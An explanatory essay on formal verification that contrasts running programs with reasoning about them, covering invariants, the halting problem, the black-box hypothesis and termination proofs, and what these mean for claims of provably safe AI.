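# What "formal" means when an AI system's behaviour is said to be proved: analysis, simulation and Turing completeness

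## What it means to know a program's behaviour formally

Formal verification is the branch of computer science concerned with proving, from a program's text, how the program will behave. Such a proof holds for every input in a stated class, including inputs the program has never been run on. Tony Hoare, one of the founders of the field, concluded in 1969 that these proofs make programming an exact science, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science*. But in *A Framework for Test and Analysis*, a chapter of a software testing textbook, Pezzè and Young (2008) considered proofs of correctness worthwhile in practice only in a few domains, for isolated critical parts such as the safety interlock in a medical device.

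AI systems are programs too, or several programs working together, and some AI safety researchers want to prove things about them. In *Using Formal Languages*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, McIlraith (2024) recommended formal languages partly as a tool for "provably safe AI". People who discuss that aim use "formal" and "proved" in several senses, so readers can easily mistake a claim made in one sense for a claim made in another.

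### One program, ten runs and a line of algebra

A program is a text of instructions that a computer can carry out. It takes an input and, if it stops, returns an output. The following program takes a whole number and doubles it:

```
double(n):
    return n + n
```

A property is a statement about what a program does, and it is either true or false of that program. For example, "the output is always even" is a property of `double`. We can test it by running `double` on the whole numbers from 0 to 9. All ten outputs, from 0 to 18, are even, but these runs don't show that the output is even for any other input, such as 10 or 3,417.

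Simulation means finding out what a program does on an input by carrying out its steps, on the original machine or on a copy. Testing is a form of simulation in which the tester chooses some inputs, runs the program on them and compares each output with what it should be. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked in 1970 that testing can reveal errors but never show that there are none, since the next run may always fail.

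Analysis means finding out what a program does by reasoning from its text, without carrying out its steps on each input. For example, `double` outputs n + n, which equals 2 × n. The output is therefore even, since an even number is by definition twice a whole number. Because n can be any whole number, this reasoning covers 10, 3,417 and every other input.

"Every whole number" needs some care, though. In the programming language Java, the ordinary type for whole numbers has 32 binary digits, which gives a range from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. A sum that exceeds the range wraps round to the other end, so doubling 2,000,000,000 yields −294,967,296. Every output is still even, because wrapping round adds or subtracts 2³², which is even. But the claim that the program doubles its input is false whenever the doubled number falls outside the range.

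For this reason a proof needs a specification, the exact written statement of the property to be proved, including which inputs it covers. The Java version meets the specification "For every 32-bit n, `double(n)` is even" but violates "For every 32-bit n, `double(n)` equals 2 × n". It would meet the second specification if that covered only inputs from −2³⁰ to 2³⁰ − 1. No derivation from the program's text can establish whether a specification describes what people actually need, a separate matter that Pezzè and Young call validation.

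The 32-bit version also shows that testing can sometimes amount to proof, despite Dijkstra's remark. It has about 4.3 billion possible inputs, so at one nanosecond per test a computer could try them all in a little over four seconds. Pezzè and Young point out that such exhaustive testing is a legitimate proof by cases. Programs generally have too many possible inputs for this. Their example, a program that adds two 32-bit numbers, has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, roughly 1.8 × 10¹⁹, and testing them all at the same speed would take about 585 years (the chapter's figure of 30,000 years comes from an arithmetic error). A language model that reads text as fragments from a set of 100,000 could receive 10⁵⁰ different prompts only ten fragments long. Testing a program on every whole number would never finish, because there are infinitely many.

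### What people mean by "formal"

In its loosest sense, "formal" describes a notation. McIlraith calls a language formal if it has a formal syntax and semantics, meaning exact rules for which expressions are well formed and what each one means. Mathematics, programming languages and even musical notation meet that standard. One of McIlraith's examples is an instruction to a household robot that the bath water must be between 38 and 43 degrees Celsius immediately before the robot lets anyone get in. An engineer can write such a requirement in linear temporal logic, a notation with symbols for "next", "always", "until" and "eventually", so that a computer can interpret it in only one way.

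Stating a property formally makes it more precise but does not prove it. "For every n, `double(n)` is odd" is false, yet it is just as formal in this sense as the true statement that `double(n)` is always even. A company that has a formal specification for its AI agent has written down what the agent should do, but the specification alone does not show that the agent does it.

Logicians often use "formal" more narrowly, to describe a derivation whose rules depend only on the form of the symbols. Kurt Gödel said in a 1933 lecture that the rules of inference "refer only to the outward structure of the formulas, not to their meaning", so a machine or a person who knew no mathematics could apply them. *Gödel et la thèse de Turing* (Cassou-Noguès, 2008), a study of Gödel's unpublished papers, traces the idea through his later notes. In a 1939 logic course, Gödel imagined a machine with a crank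 that would write down one logical truth at every turn and would reach any given logical truth after enough turns.

In the early 1930s Gödel had no exact account of what "mechanical" meant. Alan Turing supplied one in 1936, with the abstract machine described below, and Gödel regarded the question as settled after that. A passage that the logician Hao Wang published in 1974, with Gödel's permission, calls a formal system "nothing but a mechanical procedure for producing theorems". Gödel believed that reasoning also includes non-mechanical procedures, which depend essentially on what the symbols mean.

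The philosopher John Haugeland (1981), in *Semantic engines*, explains the same idea by comparing a formal system to a game. To define one, you have to specify the tokens, the starting position and the legal moves in each position. Nothing outside the game may matter, every position must be perfectly definite, and a player must be able to tell whether a move is legal by checking a finite number of things. Chess meets these conditions, and so does school algebra if the tokens are formulas and each move adds a new formula to those already on the page. The formulas mean something to the people who use them, but that meaning doesn't affect which moves are legal.

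The argument about `double` makes a very short game of this sort. Suppose the rules allow a player to copy an equation from the program's text, to write x + x = 2 × x for any whole number x, to put equals for equals, and to write "t is even" after any line that says t is 2 times a whole number. The player can then write, for a whole number n:

1. `double(n)` = n + n (from the program's text)
2. n + n = 2 × n (rule for sums)
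3. `double(n)` = 2 × n (equals for equals, lines 1 and 2)
4. `double(n)` is even (rule for "even", line 3)

These four lines are a formal proof, meaning a derivation in which every step follows a stated rule. A program can therefore check the proof by comparing patterns of characters, which requires no understanding of what a number is.

Philosophers of logic have found still more senses of "formal". Dutilh Novaes (2011), in *The Different Ways in which Logic is (said to be) Formal*, distinguished eight, some to do with forms and some with rules. Two of them bear directly on proofs by machine, and the later book *Formal Languages in Logic* (2012) begins with them. One is "de-semantification", treating symbols as marks without meaning. The other is the formal as the computable, or what a mechanical procedure can carry out. The four lines above are formal in both senses. MacFarlane (2000),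 in *What Does It Mean to Say That Logic Is Formal?*, argued that syntactic rules cannot explain what is special about logic, but checking a proof about a program does not require settling that dispute.

To know a program's behaviour formally is to derive it from the program's text, by rules a machine can check, for every input in a stated class. This requires the text to have an exact mathematical meaning, which a definition of the programming language can provide. The definition might include the rule that the instruction `x := E` changes the stored value of x to the value of E and changes nothing else. Line 1 of the proof relies on a rule of this kind for the word `return`. Hähnle (2022), in *Program and Code*, proposed keeping the word "program" for the mathematical object with its exact meaning and "code" for the thing that produces signals in a physical device. A proof from the text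 is about the program in Hähnle's sense, and it applies to the device only as far as the device follows the language definition.

An AI system can prove a theorem without anyone having proved anything about the system. If a language model writes out a proof in number theory and a machine checks every step, the result is formal knowledge about numbers, but it gives no formal knowledge of what the model will write in reply to the next prompt. For that, somebody would have to derive a statement about the model's outputs from its code and the billions of numbers that training has fixed.

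### Why checking a proof is easier than finding one

A proof checker is a program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows the rules. Lean and Rocq, two systems in which mathematicians and programmers write formal proofs, each contain one. The checker determines whether each line is a permitted starting point or follows from earlier lines by one of the rules. The proof has finitely many lines and each comparison is finite, so the checker always finishes with a yes or a no. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains that a formal system must, by definition, allow proofs to be checked in this way.

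Finding a proof is harder than checking one. Haugeland notes that a player in an average chess position has 30 or 35 legal moves, which a beginner could list without much trouble. Choosing the right one is what separates an amateur from a world champion. Similarly, if the rules permit ten moves at each point, a proof of twenty lines is one of 10²⁰ possible sequences of moves, but checking it means looking at only twenty lines.

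One can search for a proof by generating every possible sequence in order of length and checking each one, much as Gödel's machine with the crank would. If a proof exists, this method will eventually find it. If none exists, the search never ends, and the searcher cannot in general tell whether a search still under way will ever succeed. Gödel had already noted a practical weakness of such a machine in a draft of the 1933 lecture, which was that it would produce consequences at random rather than the ones people wanted.

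People who look for proofs therefore rely on what Haugeland calls heuristics, methods that often work but aren't guaranteed to, unlike algorithms, which are. AI systems that search for proofs also use heuristics, and they can produce attempts that look convincing but are wrong. These errors do little harm if a checker tests the result. *What is the kernel?*, a guide to how Lean works, explains that one can ignore errors in the search and rely only on the kernel, the small part of the system that checks the proof. It doesn't matter whether a careful logician or an erratic language model found the proof. Lean's kernel is also small enough that outsiders can write their own version and check the same proof again. The Lean reference manual cautions, however, that the check is meaningful only if the formal statement of the theorem means what people take it to mean.

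### Turing machines and programs that never stop

`double` is an easy case partly because it obviously stops, unlike many programs. The standard way to reason about all programs at once is to use the Turing machine, which Turing described in 1936.

A Turing machine has a finite number of internal states and a tape of unlimited length, divided into squares that hold one symbol each. At every step it reads the symbol on one square. That symbol and the machine's current state determine what it writes on the square, whether it moves one square to the left or to the right, and which state it enters next. In the modern version, the machine stops if it reaches a halting state. The machines in Turing (1936) had no such state, because they computed the digits of real numbers and were supposed to keep printing forever.

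The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* describes a machine with two states. Started on a blank tape in its first state, it writes 0, moves right and enters the second. There it writes 1, moves right and returns to the first. It fills the tape with 0, 1, 0, 1 without end, so nobody can finish simulating it. But we can see from its two rules what the millionth square, or any other, will contain, and this is analysis in the same sense as for `double`.

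Turing showed that a single machine, the universal machine, can simulate any other Turing machine. It reads a description of the other machine and that machine's input from its tape, then carries out that machine's steps one by one. Programs can therefore simulate other programs. A programming language is Turing-complete if it can express every computation that a Turing machine can carry out, including those that never stop. All widely used general-purpose languages, such as Python, C and Java, are Turing-complete if we ignore the limited memory of real computers. Most computer scientists accept the Church–Turing thesis that a Turing machine can compute anything computable, which would imply that no language can compute more than a Turing-complete one.

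Along with this power comes the possibility of running for ever. Consider a program that takes a whole number and keeps subtracting 2 until the result is exactly 0:

```
countdown(n):
    while n is not 0:
        n = n - 2
```

Given 6, `countdown` passes through 4 and 2, reaches 0 and stops. Given 7, it passes through 5, 3 and 1, steps over 0 to −1 and continues downwards forever. It never reaches 0 because subtracting 2 from an odd number always leaves an odd number, and 0 is even. This reasoning proves that the program never stops on 7, which watching it run could not do, because a program still running after a million steps might stop at the next one. It also follows that `countdown` stops on anything that `double` produces from a non-negative number.

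The halting problem is to find a procedure that correctly determines, for any program and any input, whether the program eventually stops. No such procedure exists. The proof appears alongside the methods for showing that particular programs stop. According to Pezzè and Young, almost every interesting property of program behaviour has the halting problem embedded in it, meaning that an infallible check for the property would yield an infallible check for halting.

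They also say that the theorem's theoretical consequences are limited. Each method of checking such a property fails to give a correct answer in finite time on at least one program, but it could still succeed on every program that anyone cares about. They add that failures are common in practice, so the theorem is a reason to examine the particular program and method, not to give up beforehand or expect success.

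### Three claims to keep apart

Suppose that φ is some property, such as "the output is always even" or "it stops on every input". A person who says that φ is provable, or guaranteed, or impossible to verify, may have any of these claims in mind:

- This program has the property: φ(P) holds for one particular program P.
- Every program in this language has the property: φ(P) holds for every P that the language accepts.
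- A procedure can tell for any program: there is one procedure that takes any program P, always stops, and answers "yes" if φ(P) holds and "no" if it does not.

The four-line proof about `double` establishes a claim about only that program. Another program in the same language needs its own proof, even if it differs by a single character. For example, changing `n + n` to `n + 1` makes the original proof invalid.

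Java also provides an example of a claim about a whole language, which Pezzè and Young discuss. A program that reads a variable before giving it a value may behave unpredictably. In the older language C, a compiler (the program that translates source text into instructions for the machine) cannot in general tell whether this will happen, because it cannot tell which paths through the text the program will ever take. Java's designers avoided this difficulty by requiring the compiler to reject any program in which some path through the text uses a variable without first giving it a value, even if the program could never take that path. Every program the compiler accepts is therefore free of the fault, without a separate proof for each one. The compiler also rejects some harmless programs, such as Pezzè and Young's example of a loop that sets a running total to zero on its first pass, which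 any human reader can see is safe.

A property of programs is decidable if a single procedure can determine, for any program and in a finite number of steps, whether the program has it. Properties of a program's text are often decidable. For example, a simple search can settle whether a program contains an instruction to print the symbol 0. Whether the program will ever print a 0 depends on its behaviour, and Turing proved that no procedure can answer that question for every program.

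Much confusion about AI systems comes from conflating these claims. Turing's theorem shows that no single procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program halts. It doesn't rule out a proof about a particular program, and `double`, for example, provably halts on every input. The theorem therefore doesn't make it impossible to prove that an AI system is safe, as is sometimes claimed. The opposite mistake is to assume that a property proved of the program that runs an AI agent also holds for the programs the agent writes and executes. Each of those programs needs its own proof, unless the agent can write only in a language that guarantees the property for every program it accepts.

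## Choosing between running a program and reasoning about it

Anyone who wants to know what a program will do can either run it or reason about its text. Running it requires no ingenuity and gives the exact output, but only for one input, and it takes as long as the program does. Reasoning can cover all inputs at once, but somebody has to find the argument, and a short one may not exist. The better choice usually depends on whether the person needs an exact output or only a property of the outputs.

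### Adding the numbers from 1 to n

The following program adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n:

```
total(n):
    t = 0
    k = 0
    while k is not n:
        k = k + 1
        t = t + k
    return t
```

When n is 4, t takes the values 0, 1, 3, 6 and 10, and the program returns 10. Each run gives the result for only one value of n and goes through the loop n times. At one nanosecond per pass, a computer would need about 32 years for n = 10¹⁸.

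To get all the answers at once, we can look for an invariant, a statement that holds before the loop starts and that each pass preserves. Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare made invariants the standard tool for reasoning about loops in the late 1960s. The invariant here is "after k passes the total is k(k + 1)/2", and the proof goes as follows:

1. Before the loop starts, k and t are both 0, and 0 × 1/2 = 0.
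2. Suppose that t = k(k + 1)/2 before some pass. The pass adds k + 1 to t, which makes it k(k + 1)/2 + (k + 1). This equals (k + 1)(k + 2)/2, the same formula with k + 1 in place of k.
3. The loop ends only when k equals n, and at that point t = n(n + 1)/2.

For n = 10¹⁸ the program would therefore return 10¹⁸(10¹⁸ + 1)/2, and nobody has to wait 32 years to find out.

The invariant doesn't prove that the loop ends. If n is −1, the program raises k from 0 to 1, 2 and so on, never reaching −1, so it runs for ever even though the invariant holds after every pass. The specification should therefore cover only n ≥ 0, where k reaches n after n passes.

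The algebra also assumes that numbers can be as large as we like. With Java's 32-bit integers, the loop gives the right answer up to n = 65,535, beyond which the total no longer fits. A programmer who replaced the loop with `n * (n + 1) / 2` would save time but introduce new errors from n = 46,341 onwards, because the program calculates the product before dividing by 2, and the product no longer fits.

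Finding an invariant is harder than checking one. A few runs can eliminate bad guesses. For example, "t = k²" holds for k = 0 and k = 1, but after two passes t is 3, not 4. Even a true statement may not work as an invariant. The total is never 2, but step 2 fails for "t is not 2", because a pass that started with k = 0 and t = 1 would make t equal to 2. The loop never reaches that starting state, but "t is not 2" doesn't exclude it. We would first have to prove something stronger, such as the formula.

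Many loops have no convenient formula. Even when a loop's exact output takes a lot of computation to find, a property of that output can be very easy to prove. Suppose we replace the line `t = t + k` with `t = t + 2 * f(k)`, where `f` is some complicated program that always returns a whole number. There may be no faster way to find the final total than to run the loop. But "t is even" is an invariant whatever `f` computes, because t starts at 0, which is even, and adding twice a whole number to an even number gives another even number.

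### Bounding the motion of a spring

In a 2024 discussion on the forum LessWrong, Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher who wants critical infrastructure to come with proofs of safety, gave the example of a harmonic oscillator, such as a weight on an ideal spring. The force pulling the weight back is proportional to its distance x from the rest position. Its equation of motion is m d²x/dt² = −sx, where m is the mass and s is the stiffness of the spring. A computer can simulate the motion by calculating the position and speed after one short time step, then after the next, but however many steps it takes, it covers only a finite stretch of time.

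We can also reason about the energy E = ½mv² + ½sx², where v is the speed. Its rate of change, v(m dv/dt + sx), is always zero because the equation of motion makes m dv/dt equal to −sx. The energy therefore keeps its starting value, much as a loop invariant stays true from one pass to the next. Neither term can be negative, so ½sx² never exceeds E, and the weight is never further than √(2E/s) from its rest position.

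Suppose the weight is 1 kilogram, the stiffness is 4 newtons per metre, and somebody pulls the weight half a metre from its rest position and lets go. E is then 0.5 joules, so the weight will never go further than half a metre from its rest position or move faster than 1 metre per second. We know this will still be true in a million years, even though we haven't calculated where the weight will be then.

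A careless simulation can get even this wrong. Euler's method, the simplest step-by-step method, multiplies the energy by 1 + h²s/m at each step of length h. With steps of 0.005 seconds, the factor is 1.0001. After 10,000 steps, or 50 seconds, the simulated energy is 2.7 times its starting value and the weight swings out to more than 0.8 metres. Better methods avoid most of this error, but we need some analysis to identify them.

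Omohundro aims to bound what a system can do rather than simulate it. The proofs use "enclosures", sets guaranteed to contain the actual behaviour, and the system is safe if the enclosure doesn't overlap the unsafe region. Researchers who estimate a neural network's outputs without running the network use the same idea. Omohundro also replied to people who cite the halting problem as a reason why nobody can verify software in general. He said engineers don't need to, because they can design their own systems in a way that makes proofs possible.

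### The "Dreams of AIXI" exchange

Two LessWrong users argued about simulation and proof in 2010, in the comments on Jacob Cannell's post *Dreams of AIXI*. AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal agent that considers every program that could account for its observations. Cannell concluded from it that intelligence is simulation, and that very intelligent systems will simulate the world in ever greater detail. He wrote that the only way to know fully what a program will do in general is "to simulate the whole thing".

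A commenter named Hollerith replied that people almost never need to know everything a program will do, and care only about a short list of properties. The owner of a program that tracks bank balances, for example, wants to know that it refuses unauthorised transactions, that every transaction leaves an audit trail, and that money neither appears nor disappears. Hollerith accepted that any given method of analysis fails on some programs, but thought that programmers could simply choose programs on which it works.

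Cannell's stronger objection was that engineers do simulate their designs, such as aircraft and graphics chips with three billion transistors, before they build them. Hollerith pointed out that chip designers already made heavy use of formal verification, but also expected human designers to go on relying mainly on running and simulating things. Hollerith's larger claim was a prediction that future superintelligent systems would have better methods, and the exchange contained little evidence for it. Cannell also argued that a proof must take more work than simulating a single input, because it covers many inputs or all of them. This is mistaken, since the short proof about `total` covers every n ≥ 0 and takes far less work than one run with n = 10¹⁸.

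To show that one can understand a program without running it, Hollerith posted a short program in the language Scheme and offered $10 to anyone who could find an input on which it failed to stop or gave a wrong answer. Hollerith had never run it. In the notation used above, it reads:

```
sum(list):
    if list is empty:
        return 0
    return first(list) + sum(rest(list))
```

A user named wnoise answered that one could "just feed it a circular list". A list in Scheme is a chain of items, each leading to the next, and a programmer can link the last item back to the first. The program then never reaches the end. Hollerith conceded the point but said the claim would have been correct for Scheme without circular lists, and noted that wnoise hadn't run anything either.

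I think Hollerith was right, in the sense that the corrected claim is true and both people reached their conclusions by analysis.

 The original claim failed because it had no exact specification of the inputs it covered.

The program as posted also contained a mistake that nobody in the exchange mentioned. It tested for the empty list with `equal`, but the standard Scheme function is `equal?`, so running it once would probably have produced an error message. A formal proof would also have exposed the mistake, since nobody can derive anything about `equal` from a language definition that doesn't contain it. Hollerith had relied on an informal reading, which is easier than a formal proof but can miss such mistakes.

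### Predicting moves and predicting results

Hollerith's other example was a chess program. Its owner wants it to play legally and to win, and can want both without knowing which moves it will make.

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment, gives one reason why it is hard to predict the moves of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's moves could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. People who play worse than Deep Blue therefore can't predict its exact moves by thought alone. As they become more confident of its strength, they can be more confident that it will win, even though they become less sure of its next move.

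A reader of the article objected that a person with enough time could predict Deep Blue's moves by working through all its computations on paper. This is correct, and a second computer could do it much faster. The principle limits what people can predict without simulating the program. Cannell also argued that the exact moves are worth having because somebody with a perfect copy of a chess program could use it to build a stronger one. A person may need the exact moves to beat the program, but not to know that it plays legally.

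Confidence that a strong chess program will win is not a proof, either. Deep Blue lost one of its six games against Kasparov in 1997. It would be much easier to prove that a program never makes an illegal move. Suppose one part of the program lists possible moves and another part chooses from the list. If the list contains only legal moves in every position, the program always plays legally however the second part chooses, so the proof doesn't need to cover that part, which is the most complicated.

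Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed something similar for AI in the essay *Knowability of FAI* (FAI means "friendly AI"). The theorem would be about the search by which the AI chooses its actions. It would establish that the AI always tries to achieve a certain goal, provided that its transistors work correctly, but not that it succeeds. Yudkowsky acknowledged that such a proof needs an exact definition of "trying", including how the AI learns about the world and recognises the things that matter in it. That definition is much harder to write down than the rules of chess.

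People can also prove results in small enough games. Computers have worked backwards through every chess position in which one side has a king and a rook and the other has only a king. This showed that the stronger side can force checkmate within 16 moves from any position it can win. We know how such a game will end if the stronger side plays correctly, even though we don't know which moves the defender will choose.

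### Why there is no general shortcut

Cannell later put the case for simulation more carefully, writing that no general method can predict the output of an arbitrary program on a given input faster than the program itself. Hollerith agreed. The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965, supports a version of Cannell's claim. It shows that for any ordinary time limit, there are yes-or-no questions that some program can answer within the limit but no program can answer in substantially less time.

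The argument works by building a program that contradicts its own prediction. Suppose that we had a predictor that takes any program and any input, with a combined length of n characters. Whenever the program would answer yes or no within n³ steps, the predictor gives the same answer in at most half that many steps. We could then write this program:

```
contrary(P):
    ask the predictor what P answers when given its own text
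    return the opposite answer
```

Apart from consulting the predictor, `contrary` does very little, so it finishes within n³ steps if n is reasonably large. The predictor must therefore be right about it. But when `contrary` runs on its own text, it returns the opposite of the predictor's "yes" or "no" answer. This makes the predictor wrong, so no such predictor can exist.

This rules out a shortcut that works for every program, but many programs have shortcuts of their own, as `total` does. The theorem doesn't establish how common such programs are. The physicist Stephen Wolfram has claimed that all but the simplest systems are typically "computationally irreducible", meaning that nobody can predict them without reproducing their steps. Krumm and Müller, in *Computational irreducibility and notions of simulation for Turing machines*, contrast such systems with the orbit of Jupiter, whose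 position on 31 January 2520 we can calculate without following the planet until then. They object that Wolfram's idea has no formal definition. They conjecture that a universal Turing machine can reproduce the output of "most" other machines only by some form of step-by-step simulation, but they were still looking for an exact version of the conjecture that might be true.

### What reading a program adds to running it

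For methods that have to work on all programs, a program's text is often of little use beyond allowing one to run it, even to somebody who only wants to know a property of the program.

The Rice–Shapiro theorem applies to any property of a program's behaviour that some method can confirm. Such a method eventually returns "yes" for every program that has the property and for no other program. For programs without the property, it may return "no" or run for ever. By the theorem, for each program with the property there is a finite list of inputs and outputs such that every program that produces those outputs on those inputs also has the property.

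A general method can confirm that a program outputs 7 on some input by running the program on more and more inputs, for more and more steps, until a 7 appears. But no general method can confirm that a program's output is always even. For any finite list of outputs from `double`, another program could match them all and still return an odd number on a later input.

This is consistent with the four-line proof that `double` is always even. A computer could find that proof by searching through all possible proofs, and it could do the same for many other programs. The theorem implies that any sound method of this kind, one that never certifies a false property, will miss some programs whose outputs are always even, though the program we care about may not be among them. The theorem is related to Rice's theorem, which concerns methods that must always answer "yes" or "no".

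If we already know that a program stops on every input, we can learn slightly more from its text than from its outputs. In *On the information carried by programs about the objects they compute*, Hoyrup and Rojas (2014) showed that the extra information is an upper bound on the Kolmogorov complexity of the function the program computes, which is the length of the shortest program for that function. Someone with a 200-character program, for example, knows that the shortest one has at most 200 characters, which no finite number of outputs could establish. This information can help a general method that only has to confirm that a function has some property, but not one that must always answer "yes" or "no".

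These results show only whether an analysis is possible, not how much computation it takes. To study the amount of computation, researchers often use Boolean circuits. A Boolean circuit has a fixed number n of inputs, each 0 or 1, and combines them through "and", "or" and "not" gates into one output. It always finishes, and one can settle any question about its behaviour by trying all 2ⁿ inputs, but with 100 inputs that takes about 1.3 × 10³⁰ runs.

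Suppose we want to know whether a circuit with n input bits ever outputs 1. If the circuit is a black box, which we can run but not look inside, we may need all 2ⁿ runs, because the only input that produces a 1 might be the last one we try. If we can see the gates, the question becomes the circuit satisfiability problem, as *A Casual Tour Around a Circuit Complexity Bound* (2011) explains. The answer is then sometimes obvious, as with a circuit whose last gate computes "x and not x", which never outputs 1. But nobody knows a method that is fast on every circuit.

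In 2001, Boaz Barak and colleagues conjectured that reading a circuit never gives a fundamental advantage over running it. Their conjecture, now known as the black-box hypothesis, concerns properties of what a circuit computes, not how its gates are arranged. Under the hypothesis, if an efficient method can decide such a property by reading the circuit, then another efficient method can decide it by only running the circuit, provided it is told a limit on the circuit's size. An efficient method may use random choices, and its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

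Proving the hypothesis would be extremely hard, because it would also prove that P is not equal to NP. If P equalled NP, an efficient method could solve circuit satisfiability by reading the circuit. We have just seen that no efficient method can solve it by running the circuit alone, so the hypothesis would be false. Barak and colleagues refuted a variant in which the method has to be correct only on circuits of a certain kind. Their proof assumes, as much of cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. On that assumption, an efficient method can learn things from the text of at least some specially built circuits that it could not learn by running them.

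Impagliazzo, Kabanets and colleagues argued in *Does Looking Inside a Circuit Help?* (2017) that refuting the original hypothesis would also be hard. They conjectured that it is false exactly if circuit satisfiability has a reasonably fast algorithm. They proved part of this conjecture: one strong kind of counterexample would allow circuit satisfiability to be solved in much less than exponential time, given some extra information that depends only on the size of the problem. In 2017 this seemed a good reason to expect no such counterexample, because most researchers then believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which even 3-SAT, a restricted version of satisfiability, takes exponential time.

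That reason depends on the Exponential Time Hypothesis being true. But even if it is false, the black-box hypothesis may still be true, because an algorithm can be faster than exponential without being efficient in the sense the black-box hypothesis requires.

There has been more progress on weaker versions of the hypothesis. Chapman and Williams (2021), in *Black-Box Hypotheses and Lower Bounds*, proved that some very limited methods of analysis gain nothing from reading arbitrary circuits. Their proof starts with a problem that is too hard for the method to solve. They build a circuit that first solves the problem and then behaves like one of two simpler circuits, depending on the answer. Only one of the simpler circuits has the property of interest, so if the method could determine whether the combined circuit has it, the method could also solve the problem that was too hard for it. The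 original hypothesis was still open when they wrote.

A person verifying a particular program is in a better position than these results might suggest. The black-box hypothesis is about methods that must handle every circuit, including circuits designed to be confusing. Programmers who want a proof can structure their program to make the proof easy, as Omohundro and Hollerith both recommended.

### Methods between simulation and analysis

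People often combine running a program with reasoning about it. The simplest combination is exhaustive checking, in which a computer runs the program on every input in a finite set. As the 32-bit version of `double` illustrated, this proves the program's behaviour for all of those inputs. The only reasoning needed is to show that the set contains every input the specification covers.

Running a program for a finite number of steps can help prove what it will do forever. Suppose a program starts with x = 0 and repeatedly adds 2, going back to 0 whenever it reaches 10. After five steps, x has gone through 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 and returned to 0. Since each step depends only on x, the program will repeat this cycle forever, and x will never be odd. The proof also requires noticing that the program has returned to an earlier state, because watching five steps doesn't by itself prove anything about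 the sixth.

Model checking applies this idea to systems that can do different things at each step, for example because they respond to a user. The model checker starts from the initial state, follows every possible step, and records the states it has reached. When it finds no new ones, it has covered every possible run, including the infinite ones. The difficulty is the number of states, since a program with only 300 bits of memory can have up to 2³⁰⁰ of them, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Much of the research on model checking looks for ways to handle large groups of states together.

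Symbolic execution also treats many cases together. It carries out the program's steps on a symbol that stands for any input, and splits into separate cases where the program makes a choice. Here is a program that removes the minus sign from a number:

```
absolute(n):
    if n < 0:
        return -n
    return n
```

If n is below 0, the output is −n, which is positive. Otherwise the output is n, which is 0 or more. Two symbolic runs therefore prove that the output is never negative, for infinitely many inputs. (In 32-bit Java there is one exception. The number −2,147,483,648 has no positive counterpart in the range, so the program returns it unchanged.)

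Twenty choices in a row may produce over a million paths. Loops are worse, because a symbolic run of `total` has to cover the loop ending at once, after one pass, after two, and so on without limit. The tool can stop after a fixed number of passes, but then its result covers only runs up to that length. Alternatively, somebody can supply an invariant that covers runs of any length.

A proof can include running the program. Each step of a run follows a rule in the definition of the programming language, so a complete record of the run is a formal proof of what the program does on that input. Georges Gonthier's computer-checked proof of the four-colour theorem, completed in 2005, depends on running a program on 633 map configurations and on a proof that the program's answers are correct.

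Avoiding simulation can make a proof feasible. Suppose we want to show that a program for adding two 32-bit numbers gives the same result in either order. Running it on every pair would take centuries, but we can prove it in one line from the rule that a + b = b + a.

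## Proving that a program stops

An invariant alone doesn't prove that a loop ends. The standard way to prove that a program stops is to find a quantity, called a ranking function, that falls at every step and cannot fall for ever. For `total`, which adds up the numbers from 1 to n, the ranking function is n − k, the number of passes still to come. If n is 0 or more, it starts at n, falls by 1 on each pass and reaches 0 when the loop ends.

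A loop must stop if every pass lowers a whole number that never drops below 0. If the number starts at 18, it can fall at most 18 times. It has to be a whole number because fractions can fall for ever without reaching 0, as 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on do. It also needs the lower limit. In `countdown`, n falls by 2 on every pass, but if it starts at 7 it skips 0 and keeps falling.

### From Euclid to Ackermann

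Euclid's algorithm, which is more than two thousand years old, finds the largest number that divides two given numbers. In the program below, `a mod b` is the remainder from dividing a by b, and the line inside the loop replaces both numbers at once:

```
gcd(a, b):
    while b is not 0:
        a, b = b, a mod b
    return a
```

Given 48 and 18, the program goes through the pairs (48, 18), (18, 12), (12, 6) and (6, 0), and returns 6. The second number goes 18, 12, 6, 0. To prove that the program stops on all whole numbers from 0 upwards, we only need to look at that second number:

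1. The loop makes a pass only if b is at least 1, so the remainder exists.
2. A remainder from dividing by b is at least 0 and at most b − 1.
3. This remainder becomes the new b, so b falls by at least 1 on every pass and never drops below 0.
4. The loop therefore ends after at most b passes.

The bound in line 4 is very loose, allowing 10¹⁸ passes for b = 10¹⁸. Suppose the second number goes from b to r and then to s. Since s is the remainder from dividing b by r, b is at least r + s, which is more than 2s. The second number therefore falls by more than half every two passes, so 120 passes are enough for b = 10¹⁸.

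Other programs need a more elaborate ranking function. This one computes a version of a function that the logician Wilhelm Ackermann published in 1928:

```
ack(m, n):
    if m is 0:
        return n + 1
    if n is 0:
        return ack(m - 1, 1)
    return ack(m - 1, ack(m, n - 1))
```

The program calls itself, so we need something that gets smaller from each call to the calls it makes. We use the pair (m, n), because m alone sometimes stays the same and n alone sometimes rises. We compare pairs in dictionary order, looking at the second numbers only if the first are equal, so (1, 1,000,000) is smaller than (2, 0). The inner call in the last line keeps m the same and lowers n. The other two calls lower m, so it doesn't matter how large their second number is.

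A pair of whole numbers can't keep decreasing for ever in dictionary order. The first number can decrease only finitely many times, and after its last decrease the second has to decrease at every call, which it can also do only finitely many times. If some call to `ack` never returned, it would have to be waiting for another call that never returned, which would be waiting for a third, and so on. The pairs in this chain would keep decreasing for ever, which is impossible, so every call returns.

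A call to `ack` may still take a long time to return. `ack(3, 3)` is 61 and `ack(4, 1)` is 65,533, but `ack(4, 2)` is 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ − 3, which has 19,729 digits. The program builds numbers only by adding 1, so it needs at least roughly that many steps, and no computer will ever finish. Anyone who needs an answer by a deadline has to include a time limit in the specification and prove that the program meets it.

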